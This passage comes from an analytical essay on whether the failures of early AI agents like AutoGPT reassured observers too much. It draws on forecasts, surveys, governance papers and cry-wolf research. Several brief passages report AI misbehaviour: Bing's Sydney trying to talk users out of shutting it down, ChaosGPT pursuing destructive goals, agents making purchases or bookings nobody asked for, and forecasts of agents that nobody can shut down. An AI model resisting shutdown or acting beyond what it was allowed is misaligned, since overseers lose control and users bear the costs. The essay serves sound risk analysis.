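Steps are also an awkward unit, because a task like "write a privacy policy" has no definite number of them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured tasks by how long they take a human. Based on METR's data, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

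If the proposal is right, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Human results did not fit the proposal. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the graph may have mixed stronger and weaker people, which would produce the same pattern.

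Ord changed position in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that every model's estimated failure rate fell as a task went on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a half-life. They do better on very long tasks than a half-life predicts, and worse on very short ones.

This correction may have gone too far. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a high risk of failure per minute on half of all tasks and a low risk on the other half. Nearly all of its successes on long tasks will be on the easier kind, so the curve flattens. The agent then appears to become safer as it works, even though its risk is constant within each task. Ord mentioned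 this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a task are equally hard when more steps follow. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause.

Given these results, accuracy on isolated steps would have overstated what the agents of 2023 could do in a long task, because one mistake makes others more likely and longer tasks are harder from the start. But with the flattened curve that Hamilton found, halving an agent's failure rate on very short tasks roughly triples the task length at which it succeeds half the time, instead of doubling it. This holds whether the curve is flat because risk falls during a task or because tasks differ. So the table of steps above shouldn't be read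 as a forecast, but an agent that fails at nearly every ambitious task can still be a few improvements away from succeeding.

### What removed the obstacles

Herd looked back on the debate around the start of 2025 and said that progress had been slower than expected, for two main reasons. Models were worse than expected at reasoning step by step, because people rarely write out their reasoning in full, so ordinary training text contains few examples. And agents had trouble with web pages. Herd had assumed that a language model could read the code behind a page, but that code is often messy, and developers spent their time working around failures to read it. The big companies had also been more interested in improving models than in improving agents.

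A change in training corrected the models' poor reasoning. GPT-4 had learned mostly by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Later models were trained with a newer form of it that uses problems a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming puzzles, so they could practise on a huge scale without a person marking their answers.

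Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that earlier methods could not do this easily because nobody knew what the best chain of reasoning, or the best recovery from an error, would look like for a language model, so nobody could write examples for it to copy. With reinforcement learning, the model has to find what works for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed in January 2025 that reasoning-like behaviour can emerge this way, and *The State Of LLMs 2025* calls its R1 model "a really big deal". According to Karpathy, most of that year's progress came from much longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size.

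This kind of training also kept earlier mistakes from causing later ones. Sinha and colleagues repeated their experiment with models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. The researchers suggest that rewarding success weakens a model's tendency to continue the text in front of it. It may also help that the models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns.

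The gains in length were large. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Addition is much simpler than running a business, and the researchers call success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But the agents of 2023 failed at this sort of simple, repeated execution.

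Tools made some steps easier. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) describes how models came to search the web for facts they didn't know and to write small Python programs for sums they would otherwise have got wrong. AutoGPT could already search and run code in April 2023, but models got better at using these tools, as METR found when it compared failed runs.

Models could also read more at once. In Kinniment and colleagues' simple scaffold, an agent whose record outgrew the model's input limit lost its earliest actions, and so could no longer see what it had already tried. Meta's Llama 3 had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and its successor, Llama 3.1, had a limit of 128,000. A higher limit can't have been enough on its own, though, because the Claude agent in the 2023 study could already read about 100,000 tokens and completed only two of the 12 tasks.

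Vision helped agents use web pages. By the time Herd looked back, Anthropic and Google had built agents that worked from a picture of the page instead of its code. In the 2023 study, five of the failed runs broke down while the agent was browsing, so browsing was a common obstacle.

Herd's account supports much of what Ruthenis said. Ruthenis had placed the fault in GPT-4's parameters and predicted that better scaffolds wouldn't fix it, and the most important fix did come from changing the models. The claim that a model's written reasoning was weaker than its internal calculations was also a fair description of GPT-4. But parameters come from training, and companies can change how they train, so a fault in GPT-4's parameters was not a fault in every model of the same general design. The joke about one silly trick was also more accurate than it seemed. Ruthenis was thinking of telling a model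 to think step by step, and training models to do that well mattered a great deal.

Herd's forecast wasn't a clear success either. AutoGPT did not lead to a major advance, and Herd had expected language-model agents to improve sooner, though Herd still expected them to become the first dangerous general AI.

### How much was the scaffold's fault

Better training is only part of the explanation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that the scaffold, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. If so, a company that tests a new model in a poor scaffold will underestimate it, and step 1 of Ruthenis's argument is weak for practical abilities, whatever its merits for extinction.

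In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how scaffolds fail by having Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues think an independent checker reading the unused evidence would have caught many of these errors. A programmer can add such a checker without retraining the model.

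Some of the failures had little to do with the agents' abilities. The wider collection that the researchers drew on included 58 failed runs from one system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter crashed the program, and the scaffold then gave a final answer that no agent had written. An observer who saw only the answer would have blamed the AI. Since the researchers studied only failed runs, their figures can't be used to tell how often agents fail, or how many of these runs would have succeeded with better software.

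BabyAGI had faults of this sort too. It let one bad answer replace the whole task list, and it never checked whether the objective had been met. A programmer could have fixed both faults without changing GPT-4, but the improved program would still have depended on a model that made frequent mistakes. Testers in 2023 saw the model and the scaffold fail together and could not tell how much each had contributed. Chen, Wang and Qu still list that question among the field's most important open problems.

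## Whether observers became less worried about agents

After AutoGPT failed, most people had reason to become slightly less worried about agents, and anyone who had feared GPT-4 itself had reason to relax much more. There is little sign in 2023 or 2024 that people relaxed more than the failure justified. Most people who wrote about the failures expected agents to improve. AI researchers' timelines got shorter, and some AI companies and policy researchers kept working on the risks of agents. But hardly any of this evidence could settle the question.

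### What would settle it

The best evidence would be estimates that the same people gave in March 2023 and again that summer, with their reasons for any change. The estimates would have to be about agents in particular, because someone can come to expect powerful AI sooner and still worry less about programs like AutoGPT.

The reasons for any change in observers' worry matter because other AI releases could also have caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 16 days before AutoGPT appeared. Chatbots were impressing people during the same months that agents were disappointing them. Metaculus, a website where users forecast events, keeps a dated record of its forecasts, but even a sudden jump in April 2023 could have been a delayed reaction to GPT-4.

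The two effects can also hide each other. For example, a researcher might have expected human-level AI in 2060 when asked in 2022, then moved her forecast to 2040 after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to 2047 after reading about AutoGPT getting stuck in loops. Comparing her answers from 2022 and late 2023 would show only that her forecast had moved 13 years earlier. It would miss the seven years she added because of AutoGPT's failure, which may have been too many.

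Researchers sometimes survey the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey in late 2019 that included some of the AI researchers from a similar survey in 2016. As a group, these researchers moved their date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, but there were so few of them that the change could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel to follow experts' views over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the panel's 2025 results, which came two years too late to capture the reaction to AutoGPT.

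Without such a panel for 2023, the next best thing is to look at what individuals wrote at the time.

### Harmless for now

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a list of forecasts in April 2023, while AutoGPT was still at the top of GitHub's rankings. He at first answered "absolutely nothing" when asked what it had accomplished, then conceded that some people had found it useful for market research. He called AutoGPT harmless "for now" and predicted that such agents would stay "severely limited" in the short term, with no string of major incidents and no major accomplishments. He thought the most successful agents would be less ambitious than AutoGPT and would stick to tasks they were known to do well, while people checked for errors.

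He did not extend any of this to later agents. "Woe to those who don't extrapolate here," he wrote. He guessed that agents would start to matter economically once they ran on something like a GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model took too long to arrive. He thought agents built on GPT-5 would be "much more robust, and a lot scarier". He apologised for giving few dates, and expected to change his mind about a lot of this by the end of May.

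Zvi gave a date for one forecast, writing that by the end of 2023 there would be agents loose on the internet that nobody could control or shut down. This was probably too early. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested that year could not even set up a Bitcoin wallet, so they probably could not have paid for their own computing power. He seems to have overestimated what agents could do in the short run.

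He also argued that it was good for people to be building agents already:

1. People will turn language models into agents whether or not it is wise. AutoGPT's popularity showed this, and ChaosGPT showed that somebody will give an agent the worst instructions imaginable.
2. If everyone waited until models were far stronger, the first agents would be highly capable from the start. He called this situation an "agent overhang".
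3. If people start with weak models, agents become dangerous gradually, so there will be warnings along the way and chances to correct mistakes.
4. It is therefore better to make agents out of GPT-4 now than out of a much stronger model later.

Step 3 works only if people learn the right lesson from weak agents. An agent that loses someone a lot of money might persuade others to take precautions. But if agents mostly get stuck in loops and people dismiss the whole idea, a few years of weak agents could leave everyone less prepared than if there had been none. So anyone who accepts the argument has a particular reason to care about false reassurance.

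Zvi did not trust people to heed the warnings and expected them to be "in denial about the implications" once agents were loose. He also predicted that when ARC Evals tested a model worthy of the name GPT-5, it would find abilities that everyone involved had previously said should rule out a release, and that the company would announce some safeguards and release the model anyway.

One remedy Zvi considered was to have people commit in advance to what would worry them. The software entrepreneur Amjad Masad had called making money "the ultimate test" for an agent. Zvi asked whether anyone would say beforehand that an agent passing that test would make them start to worry about future agents, and if not, what would. Written answers from 2023 would now show whether people kept to their own standards as agents got better or raised them each time.

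### A long way off regardless

The writer Sarah Constantin was much less worried about the near future. In an essay on why she was not an "AI doomer", she accepted that a powerful enough AI with goals of its own would threaten humanity's survival and probably be impossible to stop. But according to Zvi's summary, she expected no such AI in the 2020s and probably none in the 2030s.

This had little to do with AutoGPT's failure. In a passage that readers discussed under *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a forum post about the essay, Constantin argued that an agent has to reason about the consequences of its actions, which requires "counterfactual, causal reasoning". A dangerous AI would therefore need a model of cause and effect, and it would also need to keep its goal when its understanding of the world changed. For example, an AI told to protect a forest would have to keep protecting it after learning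 to think of the forest as a collection of molecules. Constantin thought that nobody was close to building either ability.

She also distinguished between two ways people act. Much of the time they are on autopilot, following familiar scripts, and they only sometimes stop and think carefully about a situation. Zvi took this to mean that a good version of AutoGPT might do a great deal of autopilot work, and be worth a lot of money, without being able to do the kind of thinking that would make it dangerous.

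So Constantin would probably not have been alarmed even if AutoGPT had worked well. Her estimate may have been too low, but AutoGPT's failure doesn't seem to be the reason.

Zvi praised the essay but disagreed with most of it. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals, but expected that "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" would supply them through better scaffolds. He also expected models to learn to understand causes without anyone aiming for it, because he could not see how a model could understand the world well otherwise. He was most confident in rejecting the essay's claim that there was not much money in solving these problems, since he thought a real agent would be enormously valuable. He also pointed out that "likely not in the 2030s" is not a very long reprieve.

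One reader of the forum post objected that anybody who thought the AI would be so hard to make safe ought to be very worried even if it was a long way off. Another doubted that people could tell an AI capable of long-term planning from the systems of the day, which mostly weren't. If that is right, watching an agent fail is a poor way to find out what it could do.

Ruthenis argued that AutoGPT's poor performance was evidence of safety, and so comes closer to false reassurance than Constantin does. But Ruthenis reached a fairly cautious conclusion and was right about GPT-4, so this is not a clear case either.

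### Surprised, but not reassured

People who write about AI risk had argued for years about whether advanced AI would be a "tool" that answers questions or an "agent" that pursues goals. In one online debate after GPT-4's release, a participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because models had turned out to be more general than the tool side had predicted but showed very little initiative. This surprised the participant, who had assumed that an AI with so much general ability would have to act like an agent.

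Someone else disagreed, pointing out that Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. The reply was that ARC Evals had needed to coax GPT-4 into doing things it should have done unprompted. GPT-4 had some agency, but much less than you would expect from something that can pass a law school entrance exam.

This sounds like relief, but the participant who started the exchange still believed that AI would probably become agentic and that there was plenty of time for it to do so. People can be surprised by how passive a model is without changing their forecast much.

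### Three forecasters in November 2023

*AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation published by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, is the most detailed record of what forecasters thought of the early agents. Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Daniel Kokotajlo for OpenAI, and Ege Erdil for the research group Epoch. Each had already spent hundreds of hours studying when AI would transform the world. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely within 4 years. Cotra's median was 13 years and Erdil's was 40.

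Cotra came closest to giving the failure of agents as a reason for a longer timeline. She thought that models were still bad at learning unfamiliar things from a few examples, and suggested that this was related to how ARC Evals' agents "fell over" on tasks like setting up a Bitcoin wallet. This was partly why she expected more "scale" and more "schlep" (tedious practical work) to be needed than Kokotajlo did, which was a modest and sensible adjustment for a specific weakness. But she did not think the weakness would prevent agents built from language models from transforming the world. She had come to see language models plus tinkering as the default route, whereas in 2020 she had seen it as only one of several possibilities.

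Kokotajlo was the least reassured. Seven months after AutoGPT had become a joke, he used its name for the technology he expected to transform the world. He described how AI might eventually speed up its own development, with "a million AutoGPTs running in parallel" and doing research 10 to 100 times faster than people could.

ChaosGPT also came up when one of the participants, apparently Kokotajlo, questioned Erdil about a hypothetical company that deliberately put a power-seeking AI in charge in 2030. Erdil thought that nothing notable would happen, because the AI would not be capable enough. The questioner asked which skills it would lack, and offered ChaosGPT as an example. ChaosGPT had produced only "some hilarious tweets" because it had no strategic judgement, made far more mistakes than it could recover from, and had started from a bad position, with people watching it constantly and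 no human allies.

Breaking ChaosGPT's failure into separate problems is more useful than laughing at it, because readers can then ask how long each problem will last. Developers were likely to improve agents' ability to recover from mistakes, and a company that deliberately put an AI in charge would give it a much better starting position than ChaosGPT had.

Erdil gave reasons other than the early agents' failures for his 40-year estimate. He distrusted arguments with wild conclusions and his own ability to judge them. He gave a 50% chance that forecasts based on computing power had captured most of what mattered, and if they hadn't, he saw no other clear path to such an AI. His example of a strange weakness was that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses. He thought the systems of 2030 might "lose coherence over long chains of thought", which is a fair description of what went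 wrong with AutoGPT, but he did not mention AutoGPT as a reason.

### How much a working agent would have mattered

Near the end of the conversation, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario that ended with superintelligent AI in late 2026. In the first stage, in early 2024, a company releases a better model than GPT-4. In the second, in the third quarter of 2024, the company trains that model to be an agent, and people happily let it write documents and fix code in the background. All three participants estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if they saw each stage happen.

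| | In November 2023 | After the better model | After the working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Cotra | 20% | 28% | 37% |
| Erdil | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The scenario was vague, as the participants complained at the time, so the numbers are rough. They still show that a working agent would have been important news to everyone and would have doubled Erdil's estimate.

If a working agent would make someone expect AGI sooner, the lack of one must make them expect it later. Otherwise their estimate could only go up. How far it should fall depends on how likely they thought the agent was. Suppose Cotra gave the first two stages a 25% chance of happening on time, a number invented for this example. Her 20% would then be a weighted average of 37% if they happened and a lower figure if they didn't, which works out to (0.20 − 0.25 × 0.37) ÷ 0.75, or about 14%. If 2024 ended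 without a popular agent, it would be reasonable for her to drop from 20% to 14% on that evidence alone, and a drop to 3% would be an overreaction.

Cotra made the same argument in a comment on *AI Timelines* around the start of 2025. She had expected to be able to buy an agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods well enough that she would use it. None had arrived, and agents were still useless to her. If such an agent had arrived in 2024, she wrote, that would have been some evidence for shorter timelines, so its absence was some evidence for longer ones.

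Meanwhile, agents had improved at programming tasks almost twice as fast as Cotra had expected, and on balance her timelines had become much shorter. She said they would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if the assistants she expected had also arrived. Her changes resemble those of the imaginary researcher who moves from 2060 to 2040 and back to 2047, except that Cotra explained both movements. She is also the clearest example from this period of a named person saying that disappointing agents had kept their timelines longer than they would otherwise have been.

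Whether Cotra was falsely reassured depends on how far ahead of superintelligence useful AI products arrive. She thought that most people expect a technology to be a little useful, and then very useful, long before it is powerful enough to kill them. If AI develops that way, the lack of a decent assistant in 2024 was good evidence that superintelligence was not coming by 2027. Kokotajlo hardly believed this. He thought that useful assistants might arrive only a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence in 2024 barely affected his estimate. Cotra placed herself between these two views, and she sympathized with people who felt "gaslit" by warnings about a technology that did nothing for them.

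According to the comments, Cotra had also heard from "tons of skeptics" that AI would take much longer to have large effects because it was too unreliable for people to use, and she had become less dismissive of this argument. These sceptics may be the group most likely to have been falsely reassured, since they pointed to the same faults that testers had found in AutoGPT. But this report is second-hand and does not show what they believed before 2023, when some of them may have been just as sceptical.

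### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey of AI researchers from this period does not suggest that they were reassured. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 738 responses from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, with 2,778 from October 2023, about six months after AutoGPT came out. All the respondents had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal.

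The researchers asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told people to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. They asked some participants instead when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability, including those from a similar 2016 survey.

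| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for every task had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and then moved by 13 years in little more than one. Nobody can put this down to people misremembering what they used to think, because Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had published the earlier result that August. (The figure was then 2059, which the later paper gives as 2060.)

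The exact dates are not very reliable. An AI that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the two answers were about 70 years apart. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 17 years when they asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but the answers implied 34 years when they asked for the chance by particular years. Even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, and the dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable.

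The 2022 survey covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more and a journal. People from the added venues gave similar answers to people from the original two, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. In 2023, participants also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch. They said the same about fine-tuning a language model without help. AutoGPT could not have come close to doing either of these agent tasks, but participants clearly hadn't concluded that agents would never work. Both questions seem to have been new in 2023, so there is no way to tell whether researchers would have been more or less optimistic before they saw AutoGPT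 fail.

The survey rules out one version of the claim, that AI researchers as a group came away from 2023 thinking human-level AI was further off than they had thought in 2022. It can't rule out that their forecast would have moved even earlier if AutoGPT had not failed, perhaps to 2043 instead of 2047. Grace and colleagues list ChatGPT's launch, two widely signed open letters about AI safety and new interest from governments among the events of that year, and comparing two averages cannot separate the effect of any one of them.

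The questions about dates weren't about danger either. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of participants, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This worry was about advanced AI in general, so a participant could share it while thinking that agents built from language models were a dead end.

The respondents were researchers who publish at the top conferences. They know that early versions of a technology often work badly, so they were probably among the people least likely to be misled by AutoGPT. Their answers are weak evidence of how the agents affected people who knew them only from a funny video.

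### Whether institutions lost interest

AI companies kept working on the risks of agents after AutoGPT failed, even though no model at the time could do much on its own. This suggests that the failure had not reassured them. Anthropic's first policy on dangerous capabilities, published in September 2023, included signs that a model could act autonomously among the triggers for stricter precautions. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December and made autonomy one of four risks to track, along with persuasion, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

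OpenAI also published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that December. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that systems like GPT-4 could so far "only complete a limited range of real-world tasks". They still expected systems to become more agentic in every respect, such as handling harder goals and needing less supervision.

Their main example is an assistant whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it spend money. Since each of them can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on what each should be expected to do. They proposed seven practices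 as a start:

- testing whether an agent is suitable for the task
- limiting what it can do and requiring approval for some actions
- giving it sensible default behaviour
- making its activity easy for people to follow
- monitoring it automatically
- making it possible to trace an agent back to whoever is responsible for it
- making sure that people can always stop it

AutoGPT's continuous mode removed the approval step, and the restaurant booking that O'Dell never asked for was similar to the plane ticket case, but less expensive. However, the paper made no strong recommendations about who should be accountable for what, and called for a wider public discussion first.

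Cotra's employer was also preparing for better agents. Around the time of the November conversation, she launched a programme to fund harder tests for them, with tasks that would take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. The best agents could then do tasks that take a person a few minutes. She later recalled in *AI Timelines* that she had expected agents to master most of the harder tests within two or three years. She and her employer would have had little reason to fund these tests if they thought agents had already been shown not to work.

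The policy report that discusses the 2023 agents most directly is *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop held in May 2024 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Toner and colleagues wrote that AutoGPT and BabyAGI had been of no practical use because they made so many errors, but that they had also shown that the gap between writing text and taking actions might be "much smaller than previously assumed".

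The AutoGPT episode of April 2023 showed that the early agents worked badly, which was mildly reassuring. It also showed that anyone who could write a hundred lines of code could turn a chatbot into an agent of some kind, and that a great many people wanted to. Someone who had assumed that agents would require a different kind of AI could reasonably have ended up more worried than before, even though AutoGPT failed.

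The agents of 2024 did not impress the workshop either. Participants asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it got both wrong. In earlier testing it had once picked the right book but the wrong branch, and once succeeded completely. Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were "not particularly useful today" and that few people were likely to adopt them without further advances.

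Yet the participants urged policymakers to start preparing at once, partly because companies were investing in agents. Microsoft and Google had both announced work on agents that May, and start-ups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build them. The participants disagreed about how fast agents would improve, so much of their advice was about gathering evidence. The report recommended better tests and data on how many people were using agents, how much web traffic came from them, and how far AI companies were using them to automate their own research. Regular measurements like these would make it harder to keep relying on an old impression of AutoGPT.

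Investment in agents shows that companies expected them to become useful, not that companies were worried about them. The documents all come from people who had chosen to work on agents. An official who had decided to ignore the subject because of AutoGPT would not have come to the workshop or written a report. The documents show that some well-placed people were not reassured, but they can't show how many others were.

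Laws reflect the priorities of people with no special interest in agents, but the European Union's AI Act doesn't show whether the failures of early agents reassured legislators. The Act, which they adopted in 2024, applies to systems with varying degrees of autonomy but has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission published the first draft in 2021, before AutoGPT existed, so AutoGPT's failures can't be why that draft had no such rules. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models and could have added some for agents too. The failures of 2023 may have made that seem unnecessary, but legislators may equally have thought that the general rules were enough, or had no time to add more.

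## The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in warnings, or in the people who give them, after earlier warnings did not come true. Unlike false reassurance, it can leave a person's estimate of the danger unchanged. AI companies and policy researchers kept warning about agents after the failures of 2023, but their warnings would do little good if their audience had stopped believing them.

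Maria, the imaginary observer who lowered her estimate from 20% to 19% after AutoGPT failed, could keep that estimate and still decide that people who warn about AI exaggerate. That could falsely reassure her later, because she relies on other people to tell her when agents improve and may no longer believe them.

In Aesop's fable, the boy lies about the wolf, so the villagers have good reason to stop believing him. Katja Grace, the lead author of the surveys of AI researchers, points out that people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine, usually without meaning that the person lied. People don't have the same reason to stop believing someone who honestly warned of a danger and said it had a small chance of happening.

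Applied to the early agents, the cry-wolf argument has four premises:

1. In 2023, people warned that AI agents were dangerous.
2. The agents did no serious harm.
3. The public concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm.
4. People therefore took later warnings less seriously.

The premise that the agents did no serious harm is easy to accept, since the worst results testers described were wasted money and an unwanted restaurant booking. The other three premises are much weaker.

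### What the warnings of 2023 claimed

Hardly anyone who wrote about AutoGPT in the spring of 2023 called it a threat to the public. The Center for AI Safety worried about later models. Zvi Mowshowitz called the agents harmless for now, although he expected that by the end of the year there would be some that nobody could shut down. Seth Herd's hopes for what GPT-4 could do in a better scaffold came closest to an alarm about the models of the day, but few people outside a specialist debate would have heard about his views.

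People did hear much stronger warnings about AI in those months. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then called for a complete shutdown in *TIME*. In May, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three gave a date for a catastrophe or said that the AI of 2023 put people in immediate danger. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that year that he expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years. That means between 2028 and 2043, so nobody can yet say he was wrong.

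At a conference in late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety advocates, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". One writer on AI risk had often heard this complaint from critics, but never with an example, so they asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since failed. No reply met the writer's admittedly high standard. The search was limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers were disproportionately on the same side of the debate.

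The replies included some proposals for strict rules that look excessive in hindsight. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society defined a category of models that might threaten humanity's survival if their goals went badly wrong. The category started at 10²³ calculations in training, and companies had already released models trained with more. A reader who remembers the proposal, and knows that those models turned out harmless, could understandably count it as a false alarm, even though asking for precautions at some level of computing power is not the same as predicting a disaster there.

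The cry-wolf effect depends more on what the audience heard than on what the experts said. Someone who read in April that an AI agent was trying to destroy humanity, and in May that scientists feared extinction, could easily have merged the two stories. If so, ChaosGPT's failure might have discredited people who had never been afraid of it. Nobody seems to have asked the public at the time whether they connected the two, so the third premise is a guess.

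### A backlash by 2028

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, worried in June 2023 that the campaign to raise awareness of AI risk had been "too successful too soon". He was writing about extinction warnings in general, not about agents. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but the public was hearing that the danger was urgent.

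In his scenario, the extinction that experts had warned of doesn't arrive. AI brings large benefits and some real harms, including those AI ethics researchers had long pointed to, but nothing close to a catastrophe. By 2028 "that whole 2023 furore is starting to look a bit silly", and politicians who staked their reputations on the warnings are embarrassed. But the world is only then entering the period of greatest risk, and leaders are harder to persuade than they were the first time.

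He thought such early awareness might prove necessary, and didn't conclude that the warnings had been wrong. He advised saying plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it could well take more than a decade, but that the work had to start early because it would take a long time. He also told campaigners not to gloat about winning the public debate, since they might lose it again within five years, and to stay on good terms with the AI ethics researchers, who might by then look like the ones who had been right.

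One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, and people would sense that more was coming. The reader argued that a decade is not long and that the technology would look more important by the end of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible to likely, and a strong counter-argument.

Another reader thought politics wouldn't work like that. The reader predicted that people who enjoy an impressive technology and see no disaster would decide it is safe and accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful. A third reader expected AI to cause enough visible trouble along the way to keep people uneasy.

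These replies disagree about whether visible progress in AI makes people more or less afraid. On one view, progress reminds people that the danger is growing, while on the other, each useful product reassures them because the predicted harm still hasn't come. The scenario's date is still more than a year away, but American opinion by late 2026 fits the first view better.

### False alarms about storms and ice

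Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect much more thoroughly for dangers other than AI. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of laboratory experiments. He began with a simple threat that never materialised, then varied factors such as the pace of the warnings, the probability of the threat, and whether participants could protect themselves or had to decide quickly. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm would restore credibility. He found fairly strong and reliable effects, but he had deliberately made the threats intense to reduce the influence of personality differences. A news story about AI is unlikely to affect people as strongly.

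Tornado warnings provide real-world evidence. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three in four tornado warnings were false alarms in the early 2010s. The share varies across the country, so Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared similar tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to see whether they hurt more people in places with more false alarms.

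Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes were expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Fewer false alarms had about as large a benefit as earlier warnings. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't save lives by changing how readily it issued warnings, since warning more readily would catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms.

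This is the best evidence that false alarms can kill, but it is indirect, because casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe storms about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, or to do anything at all to protect themselves. The correlation between false alarms and sheltering was weak, at about −0.2, and the researchers urged "significant caution" until others had confirmed the result.

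The interviews also raise doubts about the usual explanation that people stop responding because they are fed up with false alarms, since most of those interviewed thought false alarms were rare. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. Once the researchers took other factors into account, a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict what its residents thought the rate was, and their beliefs didn't predict what they did. So the actual rate seems to have affected behaviour without people being aware of it, or counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that the researchers didn't measure.

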